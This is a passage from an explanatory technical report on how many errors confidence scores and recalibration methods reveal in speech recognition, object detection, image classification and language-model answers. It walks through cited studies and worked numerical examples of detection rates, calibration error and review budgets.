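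The share of confident errors hardly changes until the noise is clearly louder than the speech, and then it more than quadruples. WER starts to climb earlier, below about 0 dB. So in moderate noise, Whisper makes more mistakes but still gives many of the extra ones low scores, which it no longer does when the noise is very loud.

The "selective scaling" columns show the effect of a correction that Huo and colleagues designed. It builds on temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that divides the network's raw numbers by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax step. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. In the earlier example, where the raw numbers were 4 for "eighty", 2 for "eight" and 1 for "eighteen", a temperature of 2 lowers the score of "eighty" from 0.84 to 0.63.

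Ordinary temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every token, including tokens whose scores are already accurate. Huo and colleagues trained a small network to identify tokens that are probably wrong despite high confidence, using the token's identity, its closest competitors and the first three seconds of audio. A second network assigns each of these tokens a temperature above 1, so the correction can only lower a score.

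Between −18 and −5 dB, the correction cut ECE from 0.086 to 0.036 and confident errors from 11.1% to 6.6% of tokens. A team with a fixed threshold of 0.70 would therefore miss about 40% fewer errors. But the scores became only slightly better at separating wrong tokens from right ones. The equal error rate, where the percentage of wrong tokens missed equals the percentage of right tokens flagged, fell from 28.8% to 27.8%. So most of the gain at 0.70 probably comes from sending more tokens to review.

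The correction also made calibration worse between −5 and +5 dB, probably in part because Huo and colleagues trained the networks only on speech in loud noise. Another likely cause is that only about 30% of the tokens the first network flagged were confident errors. The correction lowered the scores of the rest too, which can turn good calibration into underconfidence.

All these figures leave out obvious hallucinations, passages of fluent text that nobody spoke. Huo and colleagues removed outputs with a low average token probability, a high estimated probability that the audio contained no speech, or a compression ratio that suggested abnormal text. This filter can lower the measured detection rate by removing low-scoring errors that a reviewer would have seen, or raise it by removing hallucinations with high token scores, which a reviewer would have missed. The results describe Whisper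 with this filter, and a team that runs it without one could get quite different numbers.

Recordings from real rooms are difficult too, even without artificial noise. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, tested NVIDIA's Nemotron Speech Streaming, a recogniser that transcribes speech as it arrives, on meetings and dinner parties recorded from across the room. They compared six ways of scoring tokens. The table shows how many errors two of them found when 50% or 70% of the flagged tokens were wrong: entropy, which needs no training, and their own scorer, which they trained on the recogniser's internal data.

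| Recordings | Tokens in error | Entropy, 50% precision | Trained scorer, 50% precision | Entropy, 70% precision | Trained scorer, 70% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 21.5% | 23.8% | 61.7% | 4.0% | 32.5% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 (meetings) | 16.4% | 28.6% | 68.7% | 6.3% | 39.4% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 24.8% | 49.7% | 80.3% | 18.5% | 49.4% |
| DiPCo (dinner parties) | 19.3% | 29.0% | 36.6% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

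The detection rate depends heavily on how many false alarms a team will accept. On the AMI meetings, requiring 70% precision instead of 50% cuts the trained scorer's detection rate by almost half and entropy's by five-sixths. It also depends on the training data. The scorer did poorly on DiPCo after training on 0.7 hours of DiPCo speech, but a version trained on 28.5 hours of CHiME-6 found 58.0% of DiPCo's errors at 50% precision and 24.4% at 70%.

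"Error" has an unusual meaning in this study. Parashar and colleagues compared the distant recording's transcript with the same recogniser's transcript from a microphone close to the speaker. They wanted to find errors that the speaker could fix by repeating the words, so a word that the recogniser gets wrong in both recordings doesn't count. The detection rates therefore cover errors caused by poor sound but not, for example, homophones that the recogniser would confuse in any room.

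The other four were trained scorers from other research groups. *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (2025) uses the recogniser itself as the scorer.

 

All the detection rates so far come from dedicated recognisers. They may not carry over to language models that accept speech directly.

### Hallucinations

The three signals that Huo and colleagues used as a filter are built into Whisper. If they suggest that an output is unreliable, Whisper transcribes the audio again, choosing tokens more randomly. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the same signals detect hallucinations in transcripts of real speech. The test used 3,611 outputs from Whisper large v3, and human annotators had marked 858 of them (24%) as hallucinations.

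A simple classifier trained on the three signals reached an F1 of only 23.6%. Flagging every output would have scored higher. It would catch every hallucination, with a precision equal to the share of outputs that are hallucinations, which gives an F1 of 38% on the full dataset. The reported accuracy figures suggest that hallucinations are rarer in the test recordings, at about 15%, but flagging everything would still reach an F1 of about 26% there. F1 also depends on the classifier's cut-off, so the signals may be more informative than the 23.6% suggests. Even so, a filter based on them would probably miss many hallucinations.

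Jasiński and colleagues got much better results from Whisper's internal states. Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the transcript, has 32 layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. A second network read these numbers from intermediate layers over the whole output and judged whether it contained a hallucination. On the test recordings, it caught 66.7% of hallucinations with a precision of 58.1%, for an F1 of 62.1%. (The paper also gives an F1 of 65.5%, but that figure matches its cross-validation results.)

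This method needs no correct transcript, but it needs access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial transcription service usually don't have. Methods that use only the text did worse without a correct transcript to compare against. A classifier using features such as typing speed in characters per second and how predictable the wording was reached 37.7%, and a large language model reached 32.8%.

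Short hallucinations were the hardest to find. The network that used the internal states caught 59% of single-word hallucinations, but its detection rate rose to 75% on clips longer than eight seconds. Three detectors, two of which were given the correct transcript, all missed the same 12% of hallucinations, nearly all of them single inserted words such as "was". The detectors classify whole clips, so a reviewer still has to find the invented words.

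### Missing words

Kuhn and colleagues had to leave 7,489 deletions, about nine per three-minute transcript, out of their detection rates because missing words have no confidence score. The nine recognisers' word error rates average 11%, which implies roughly 42,000 errors in total, so deletions would make up about 18% of them.

Counting these deletions as missed failures lowers the detection rate:

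overall detection rate = detection rate for errors with scores × (1 − share of errors that are deletions)

Flagging every word in the transcripts would catch only 82% of the errors, unless the reviewer also noticed missing words. The nine measured detection rates average 52%, so the overall rate is about 0.52 × 0.82, or 43%.

Leaving out deletions can also make a check look better than it is. Suppose a recogniser makes 100 errors, all with scores, and the check flags 40 of them. After an update, the recogniser drops 30 of the words it had got wrong with high scores. The check now flags 40 of 70 scored errors, so the measured rate rises from 40% to 57%, although the transcript still has 100 errors and the reviewer sees the same 40. Bondarenko and colleagues warn that a recogniser could do well on their measure by outputting only its safest words, though the problem would show up in its WER.

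Software can estimate where words are missing by examining the gaps between tokens. The recogniser that Parashar and colleagues used moves through the audio in steps of 80 milliseconds and outputs either a token or a blank at each step. If it gave a fairly high probability to some token during a run of blanks but never output it, a word may be missing. A word may also be missing if a separate speech detector finds speech in the gap. The trained scorer uses both signals to give the next token a risk of deletion and an estimate of how many words are missing before it. An extra position at the end covers words lost after the last token.

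This lets a system ask about a missing word. In the proposed design, the system quotes the words on either side of the gap and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. In simulations on the AMI meetings, repeating the flagged passages removed 16% to 23% of word errors, with fewer than six interruptions a minute. The detection rates in the table above combine deletions with wrong words, so we can't tell from them what share of missing words the scorer finds. The labels are also imperfect, because a close microphone can pick up a neighbour's words, which then count as deletions from the speaker's transcript.

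### Differences between speakers

A single detection rate can hide large differences between groups of speakers. For example, two hypothetical groups each speak 1,000 words, and the review threshold is 0.90. In the first group, 900 words score 0.98 and 100 score 0.60. In the second, whose speech is harder for the recogniser to transcribe, 700 score 0.98 and 300 score 0.60.

| Group | Errors above threshold | Errors flagged | Detection rate | Residual error rate |
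|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, calibrated | 18 | 40 | 69% | 2% |
| Second group, calibrated | 14 | 120 | 90% | 2% |
| Second group, words scored 0.98 only 90% correct | 70 | 120 | 63% | 10% |

With calibrated scores, the second group has more errors but a higher detection rate, and unreviewed words are equally reliable in both groups. However, reviewers have to check three times as many of the second group's words. If the high scores are overconfident only for the second group, its unreviewed words are wrong five times as often as the first group's, and reviewers can't detect this from the scores alone.

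Related speech technologies show evidence of this kind of miscalibration. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, describes work by Estevez and Ferrer (2023) on speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. They found that calibration became much worse for under-represented accents even when the system's ability to tell speakers apart stayed stable. The survey also reports that ECE varies between demographic groups in systems that predict depression and anxiety from speech. Neither result measures how many transcription errors a review would catch.

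*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) compared word confidence scores from two recognisers and found that they varied with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance. A threshold chosen on calm speech might therefore flag a different share of errors when the speaker is angry or upset.

Confidence scores can still be useful for speech that recognisers handle badly. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, trained a language model to correct transcripts of people with speech disorders and gave it word-level uncertainty estimates. WER was 10% lower on one set of spontaneous speech and 47% lower on another dataset, TORGO, than with correction by a language model without these estimates. These gains in accuracy don't show what share of errors had low scores.

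Earlier work used confidence models to find the groups themselves. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models*, trained a model to predict whether a recogniser would transcribe an audiobook clip perfectly. Its AUROC was only 0.73, but after further training it could identify clips from groups with unusually high error rates, without needing the speaker's age or gender at that stage. A team could use such a model to decide whose speech to check more closely, but would still need correct transcripts from those speakers to measure the detection rate for them. Parashar and colleagues note that they haven't measured how their system performs for speakers with under-represented accents.

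## How many errors do confidence scores reveal in vision and language models?

Object detectors miss objects, much as speech recognisers drop words, and these misses can outnumber all their other failures. A detector draws many candidate boxes on an image, gives each a label and a score, and discards those that score below its operating threshold. A reviewer can check a box mistakenly kept around a shadow, because it has a score, but has nothing to check if the detector discards the only box around a pedestrian. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) note in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that such a miss "leaves no trace at run time".

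The operating threshold limits what a review can flag later. Suppose a detector keeps boxes that score 0.50 or more, and reviewers check those below 0.70. If a pedestrian's best box scores 0.35, the detector discards it and reviewers never see it. Lowering the operating threshold to 0.30 would put that box in the queue, along with many false ones. Even then, reviewers wouldn't see objects for which the detector proposed no box.

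Oksuz and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should judge a detector at the threshold it will actually use. Taylor and colleagues report that Oksuz's team trained a detector on driving images from nuImages and tested it on driving images from BDD45K. Of the boxes the detector kept, 13.2% were false, but it missed 58.1% of the objects, even though a box needed only a small overlap with an object to count as correct. If these rates hold across all objects combined, then for every 1,000 objects the detector finds 419, misses 581 and adds about 64 false boxes. A reviewer who checked every box would catch the 64 false ones, about 10% of the 645 failures.

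Taylor and colleagues propose choosing the operating threshold by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed object. Call that number λ. If a candidate box has a probability p of containing a real object, keeping it adds 1 − p false alarms on average. Discarding it adds p missed objects, which are as bad as λ × p false alarms. Keeping the box is better when 1 − p is smaller than λ × p, which means:

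p > 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

An operator who accepts nine false alarms per avoided miss should keep every box with a probability above 0.10. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If 20% of boxes scored 0.05 contain objects, an operator who treats the raw score as a probability will discard boxes worth keeping.

Detecting more objects can mean raising many more false alarms. Hulsman and colleagues (2025), whose results Taylor and colleagues summarise, set the threshold of a lung-nodule detector so that it would miss at most 10% of nodules per scan on average. The detector found 91% of the nodules that at least three readers had marked, with 2.25 false alarms per scan. On the set of nodules with low agreement between readers, it raised 118 false alarms per scan.

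### Which boxes count towards calibration?

An object detector can look well calibrated because its expected calibration error (ECE) includes low-scoring boxes that the system later discards. Suppose a detector proposes 10,000 candidate boxes. Of these, 9,000 score 0.01, and 1% of them contain an object, so their scores are perfectly calibrated. The other 1,000 score 0.90, but only 80% contain an object. The ECE over all candidates is 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01. If the system keeps only boxes that score above 0.50, the ECE of the boxes it uses is 0.10.

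Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) showed, as Taylor and colleagues report, that common tests of object detectors measure calibration and accuracy on different sets of predicted boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues measured both on the boxes that a deployed system would keep. On street scenes with artificial fog, recalibration cut the calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0. This error also reflects how well the boxes fit the objects, but the fog still made the detector worse at placing its boxes.

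Neither choice of boxes accounts for missed objects, so a detector with an ECE of 0 could still miss half of all objects. Researchers also haven't settled on one definition of calibration for detectors. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) points out that the usual plot covers only a detector's highest predicted probabilities. *Beyond Classification* (2023) says calibration is hard to define for detectors because their designs vary so much.

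### Image classifiers

An image classifier labels every image, so every error has a confidence score. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested how well the highest softmax probability separates wrong labels from right ones. They ran five classifiers, which recognise 1,000 kinds of object, on 77 sets of difficult images. In 75 of the sets, the images had artificial damage such as noise or blur. The other two were ImageNet-A, natural photographs that classifiers tend to mislabel, and ImageNet-R, artworks and other renditions of objects.

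The softmax score had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the classifier, so a randomly chosen wrong prediction outscored a randomly chosen right one about one time in six. On ImageNet-A, AUROC ranged from 0.55 for ResNet-50, barely better than chance, to 0.70 for the best classifier.

Shin and Kim report how well the scores rank errors, not how many errors score above a given threshold. An identity that Gulati and Wunder prove gives a rough translation. If we average the detection rate over every possible review budget, from 0% to 100%, the result is:

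average detection rate = error rate ÷ 2 + (1 − error rate) × AUROC

If 40% of labels are wrong and AUROC is 0.83, the detection rate averaged over all review budgets is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.83, or 70%. Reviewing images at random would average 50%. However, a team has only one budget, usually a small one, and the detection rate at that budget can be far from the average.

The softmax score misses some errors because it reduces a lot of information to one number. One of the classifiers, ViT-B/16, turns each image into 768 numbers, called features, before it chooses a label. For any given image, a small change to the features noticeably affects the score only along one direction, and has almost no effect in the other 767 dimensions. An image that is very unusual for its label can therefore have the same score as a typical one.

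CANARY, Shin and Kim's method, recovers part of the missing information. It first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. These directions mostly separate the classes, which the softmax score already reflects. In the remaining dimensions, it measures the distance from a new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class. A large distance means the image is unusual for that class.

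The method then ranks both signals against those of correctly classified validation images. This gives two numbers from 0 to 1, where a higher number means that the image looks more like a correct one. A weight w, chosen on ordinary images, combines them:

combined score = w × ln(softmax rank) + (1 − w) × ln(distance rank)

Suppose w is 0.80 and two images have a softmax rank of 0.90. The first also has a distance rank of 0.90, so its place in the queue doesn't change. The second has a distance rank of 0.02, which gives it the same combined score as an image that ranks 0.42 on both measures, so reviewers reach it much sooner.

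| Classifier | Softmax AUROC, ordinary images | Weight on softmax | Softmax AUROC, difficult images | Combined AUROC, difficult images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

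The combined score matched or beat softmax in 379 of 385 tests, and its worst loss was 0.0002, so it is safe to add. The benefit is small, however. With 40% of labels wrong, even EfficientNet-B4's gain would raise the average detection rate only from 69.9% to 70.4%. The gain on ImageNet-R was larger, at 0.028.

Adding the distance signal helps less as the softmax score gets better at ranking ordinary images. A second signal can help only where softmax ranks a wrong label above a right one, and a better score makes fewer of these mistakes. The two signals also overlap. When Shin and Kim used distance alone, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all training images raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined distance with softmax, the same change raised it by only about 0.2 points on ordinary images.

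Two versions of ViT-B/16 differed only in their final training, so classifier design can't explain the difference in their gains. The version with a softmax AUROC of 0.878 on ordinary images gained 0.08 percentage points on the difficult sets, and the version with 0.865 gained 0.42. But a weak softmax score doesn't guarantee a large gain, because the features must also contain a useful signal. ResNet-50 had the most room for improvement on ImageNet-A, where its softmax score was close to chance, yet the combined score raised AUROC by only 0.0025.

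### Finding an error and predicting its effect

Language models often build on their own earlier output, so a wrong step can lead to a wrong final answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied this in small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) using arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. In some conversations, they replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue.

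Researchers compared a model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, and a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal states. They trained the probe on conversations with and without planted errors.

Stated confidence did not help find errors. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence rating, the models used only two values, and the answers in both groups were wrong about equally often, though the error rates aren't reported. Checking the low-confidence group would therefore catch about as many errors as checking the same number of answers at random. When not asked for a rating, the standard models never expressed doubt.

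The table gives AUROC for the other signals. The first two result columns show how well each signal separates conversations with a planted error from those without one.

| Model | Probe, planted error | Best token-probability signal, planted error | Probe, spoiled final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
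| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

Some token-probability signals were worse than chance. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, in thinking mode, its highest entropy had an AUROC of 0.31. The model was less uncertain after a planted error than without one, so a reviewer who started with the most uncertain outputs would tend to see the outputs without errors first.

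The probe's near-perfect results probably overstate how well it would find a model's own mistakes. Unlike the token-probability signals, it had training examples, and the planted errors may be easy to spot from the text alone. A probe that used only the average of the input embeddings, before any layer of the model had processed them, reached an AUROC of about 0.91. However, after training on four types of error, the probe recognised the fifth with an AUROC of at least 0.91 in every model, so it hadn't only memorised cues specific to each type.

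Goel and colleagues also tested whether the probe's scores could predict a spoiled final answer, which they defined as a case where the model solved the original problem but got the altered version wrong. Among conversations with a planted error, the scores predicted this no better than chance.

Both results can be true because the probe gives a high score to nearly every planted error, whether or not the model recovers from it. Suppose ten planted errors all score 0.99 and four of them lead to wrong final answers. The probe has found all ten errors, but its scores can't be used to tell which four affect the answer. When the model redid the earlier step to remove the error, the share of cases the probe flagged fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but the final answers were no more accurate.

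The evidence on spoiled answers is limited, however, because the standard models solved only 23% to 31% of the original problems. In most cases, there was no correct answer for a planted error to spoil. The probe might do better with models that solve most of the problems.

A detection rate therefore depends on what counts as a failure. This probe detects nearly all wrong intermediate steps. But for finding final answers spoiled by an earlier error, reviewing the highest-scoring conversations is no better than picking at random among conversations with errors.

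### Reviewing 5% of a language model's answers

Gulati and Wunder measured how many wrong final answers a small review would catch. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved school maths problems from GSM8K and harder problems from MATH. Each model then judged whether its own answer was correct. One confidence score was the probability of YES rather than NO in that judgement. The other came from a probe, trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, that used the model's internal states during the judgement.

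The table shows the detection rate when reviewers check the lowest-scoring 5% of answers. It also shows the highest possible rate, which is the review budget divided by the error rate. If half of all answers are wrong, checking 5% of them can't catch more than 10% of the errors.

| Model and problems | Answers wrong | Highest possible rate | YES probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 82% | 26% | 49% |
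| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 28% | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The probe's detection rate was lowest for Llama on MATH, although its selection of answers there was the best. Practically every answer it flagged was wrong, but the budget ran out after a tenth of the errors, so a better score couldn't have caught more. For Gemma on GSM8K, the budget was large enough to flag most of the errors, but the YES probability found only about a quarter of them.

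The results also show why AUROC can mislead a team that can review only a few answers. For Qwen on GSM8K, the YES probability had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858), although the difference could be due to chance. Yet when 5% of answers were reviewed, the probe caught nine percentage points more of the errors. AUROC gives as much weight to a review of 80% of answers as to one of 5%, and the probe's advantage was in small reviews. When 20% of answers were reviewed, the probe no longer had a clear lead for Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K.

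Between 68% and 96% of the YES probabilities, depending on the model and problems, were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. A team with a fixed threshold would therefore have little control over its workload, because raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 would add few answers to the queue. The tiny differences among extreme scores still help to rank errors. For Qwen on GSM8K, AUROC fell from 0.873 to 0.582 when Gulati and Wunder used only the YES or NO verdict.

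The probe's advantage depends on having labelled answers from the same kind of problem. When the probe was trained on one set of problems and tested on the other, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than when the training and test problems came from the same set. The YES probability, which needs no training, then did better than the probe in five of six cases. The two sets also used different numerical precision and length limits, so the type of problem may not be the only cause.

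### Failures that leave no low score

Missing outputs, unfamiliar inputs and consistently learned mistakes can all escape a review of low scores, but they need different remedies.

Missing outputs have no confidence score to adjust, but some are easy to find in other ways. Gulati and Wunder left out 534 of Llama's 5,000 answers to MATH problems because the model reached its length limit before giving a final answer. Counting these as failures would have raised the error rate from 49.4% to 54.8%. Software can flag all of them by checking whether the answer is complete. A missed pedestrian is harder to find because software has no correct count of the people in the image to compare against.

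Unfamiliar inputs can get high confidence scores because softmax compares only the labels the classifier was trained on. CANARY's distance measure can detect images that look unusual for their label, which is why it helps most on some natural photographs and artworks.

That distance can't reveal an error when an image looks typical of the wrong class, a limitation Shin and Kim acknowledge in their method. If a classifier has learned features that make one kind of animal look like another, the softmax score can be high and the distance small, so both support the wrong label.

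Language models can have the same problem when they judge their own work. A model may use the same wrong method to answer a question and then to approve the answer. A probe might not help, because it may have learned to detect whether the model treats its answer as correct, rather than whether the answer is correct. Gulati and Wunder can't rule this out, since the two usually agree in their training data.

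Asking a model again doesn't always correct its errors either. In a separate test on GSM8K, Llama and Gemma attempted each problem five more times, and the most common answer became the final one. Llama's first attempts included 229 wrong answers. Voting corrected 120 and left 109, or 48%. Gemma made only 77 errors, but 58, or 75%, were still wrong after the vote. On some of these problems, all five attempts may have gone wrong in different ways, and their disagreement would reveal the error. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, checking for agreement won't detect the error, and reviewers need a correct solution from another source.

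## Does recalibration catch more failures or only correct the estimate?

Recalibration adjusts a trained system's scores to match its observed accuracy. This can bring the detection rate estimated from the scores much closer to the true rate. But if a team reviews a fixed share of outputs, starting with the lowest scores, recalibration catches more failures only when it changes how the outputs are ranked, which the standard methods mostly don't do.

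### Four standard methods

Each method needs a calibration set, a collection of outputs that people have marked right or wrong, to fit a rule that converts old scores into new ones. Developers keep this set separate from the training data because models are usually more accurate and more confident on their training examples than on new ones.

Histogram binning divides the scores into ranges and replaces every score in a range with that range's accuracy. If 85 of the 100 calibration outputs between 0.90 and 1.00 are right, every future output in that range gets a score of 0.85. The method's weakness is that each range needs its own labelled outputs. If 2% of outputs in the top range are wrong and the calibration set has 50 outputs there, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 is wrong. The method would then give the whole range a score of 1.00, which implies that it contains no errors.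 If only that range escapes review, the score-implied detection rate becomes 100%.

Isotonic regression lets the data determine the score ranges but requires that new scores never fall as old scores rise. It sorts the calibration outputs by score and marks each one 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Wherever a value is higher than the next, it averages the two, repeating this until the sequence never falls. For example, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1. With little data, a short run of right outputs at the top of the ranking is enough to produce a new score of 1.00.

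Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b. One version starts from the log-odds of the score, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)):

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × log-odds + b)))

Software finds the values of a and b under which the right and wrong outputs in the calibration set are most probable. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 had real accuracies of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, and the best fit is a = 0.67 and b = −0.22. A score of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39, so the sum inside the formula is 0.67 × 1.39 − 0.22 = 0.71, and the new score is 0.67.

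Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature, which divides the network's raw outputs (logits) before the softmax step. Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026) object in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* that many systems don't give users the logits. But anyone who has the probabilities of all the options can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1 ÷ temperature and rescaling them to add up to 1.

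The table shows the results of applying the four methods to the worked example, with all 1,000 outputs as the calibration set. Temperature scaling here treats each score as the probability of "right" when the two options are right and wrong.

| Method | New scores for 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 | Score-implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 | 58% |
| Histogram binning | 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 | 38% |
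| Isotonic regression | 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 | 38% |
| Platt scaling | 0.85, 0.67, 0.45 | 40% |
| Temperature scaling (temperature 1.7) | 0.85, 0.69, 0.50 | 37% |

The true detection rate is 38%, so all four methods correct the estimate. Platt and temperature scaling don't match the accuracy at every score because their curves aren't flexible enough. For example, when there are two options, temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged.

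That rigidity is an advantage when labels are scarce, since one or two numbers take less data to estimate than a dozen separate accuracies. But these methods can also fail when the calibration set contains few or no errors. If it contains none, the best fit pushes every score towards 1. If it contains only two or three, and they happen to have high scores, Platt scaling can produce a negative a, which would reverse the review queue. Vennos and colleagues' own method includes a statistical test of whether the scores need recalibrating, which helps a team avoid adjusting good scores to fit noise.

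### The same budget catches the same failures

In the worked example, the team reviewed the 200 outputs scoring below 0.90 and caught 75 of 195 errors. After exact recalibration, the scores are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, but the 200 lowest-scoring outputs are the same, so reviewing them catches the same 75 errors. Only the team's estimate of its detection rate changes, falling from 58% to 38%.

A recalibration rule is strictly increasing if it always gives the higher new score to the output with the higher old score. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* that such a rule leaves AUROC unchanged. It also leaves the error rate among released outputs unchanged for any given review budget.

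The threshold has to change with the scores, however. All the new scores are below 0.90, so a team that kept its old threshold would flag all 1,000 outputs. It would catch every error but have five times as many outputs to review. Any threshold between 0.70 and 0.85 would restore the old queue.

Whether flagging everything is a mistake depends on why the team chose 0.90. Suppose releasing a wrong output costs ten times as much as reviewing an output. A review is then worth its cost if the output has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, which means a calibrated score below 0.90. The top group's real error rate is 15%, so reviewing its 800 outputs would cost as much as releasing 80 errors and would prevent up to 120. In that case, the recalibrated scores are a good argument for a larger review budget.

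The change was abrupt when Dey and colleagues recalibrated a Qwen language model's scores for harder maths problems. Before recalibration, 73% of the answers passed without review under the same cost rule, though none of them scored above 0.900015. After recalibration, the highest score was 0.899516, so every answer went to review.

A team with labelled outputs could also skip recalibration and use the labels to choose a threshold directly. In 23 of 24 settings that Dey and colleagues compared, thresholds fitted to the original scores led to lower average losses than thresholds fitted to the recalibrated ones. (The original scores in that comparison had already been through one round of recalibration.)

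### Ties, reversals and rounding

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal. Suppose 100 outputs score 0.90 and include 10 errors, while another 100 score 0.92 and include 20 errors. The team can review only 100 of these outputs.

- In the original order, it reviews the outputs scored 0.90 and catches 10 of the 30 errors.
- Isotonic regression gives both groups 0.85. Picking 100 at random from the tied outputs catches 15 errors on average.
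- Histogram binning with a separate range for each group gives them 0.90 and 0.80. The team now starts with the outputs that used to score 0.92 and catches 20.

Recalibration catches more failures where a higher score really goes with lower accuracy. In a small calibration set, though, an apparent drop in accuracy at higher scores could easily be due to chance, and histogram binning would then reverse a correct ranking.

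Temperature scaling can change how outputs rank by confidence when there are more than two labels. Suppose one output has probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for three labels, and another has 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. The first has the lower top score, so a reviewer would check it first. At a temperature of 2, the top scores become 0.52 and 0.47, so the reviewer would check the second output first. Its top score falls further because a higher temperature adds more probability to two unlikely labels than to one likely alternative.

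In speech recognition, recalibration can also change how words rank by confidence, because token scores have to be combined into word scores. Applying a strictly increasing rule to the token scores can change the ranking if each word's score is the mean of its token scores, but not if it is the lowest of them.

Temperature scaling can also preserve a ranking of scores that rounding would destroy. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so softmax scores very close to 1 become exactly 1 and tie. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that this rounding affected 82% of the scores from one classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. AUROC was 0.86 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit. They recommend using the higher precision or applying a temperature before the softmax step. Recalibrating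 the rounded scores can't restore the ranking, because no rule can separate outputs that all score exactly 1.

### Recalibrating groups separately

Recalibration can catch many more failures if it uses information that the score leaves out. Suppose a speech recogniser outputs 500 words from clean recordings and 500 from noisy ones, and gives every word a confidence score of 0.90. The clean words are 95% accurate and the noisy ones 70%, so there are 25 errors among the clean words and 150 among the noisy ones, or 175 in total. The team can review half the words.

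| Recalibration | Clean words | Noisy words | Detection rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% | 17.5% |
| One rule for all words | 0.825 | 0.825 | 50% | 17.5% |
| A separate rule for each group | 0.95 | 0.70 | 86% | 5% |

In the first two rows, every word has the same score, so the team can only review a random half. With separate rules, it reviews the noisy half and catches 150 of the 175 errors.

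Dey and colleagues give a formula that shows how much a single rule can achieve. It uses the average squared error, which is the average of (outcome − score)², where the outcome is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

squared error = unpredictable part + part hidden by the score + part due to wrong score values

For the words scored 0.90, this is 0.1288 + 0.0156 + 0.0056 = 0.1500. A single rule can remove only the last term, (0.90 − 0.825)². The middle term, 0.125², is the variance of the two groups' accuracies around their average. It is nearly three times as large as the last term, and removing it requires knowing which words came from noisy recordings.

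Groups are useful only if software can identify them before review. Software can usually do this for noise by estimating the noise level from the audio. Each group also needs its own labelled outputs, so splitting the calibration set too finely causes the small-sample problems described above.

Dey and colleagues tested whether using more information than the original confidence score gives better estimates of whether an answer is right. For four language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, they trained a predictor to make this estimate from the model's internal states and the probabilities of all the allowed answers. They then approximated its predictions with a rule that used only the original score and never reversed the order in which that score ranked the answers. On yes/no questions, the predictor had a lower squared error than the rule for all four models, by 0.012 to 0.017. On science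 questions, its advantage was clear for only one of the four.

A lower squared error doesn't guarantee better decisions about what to review. For the Llama model on the science questions, the predictor led to worse decisions than a simpler score did at every review cost tested.

### Subgroup errors that cancel

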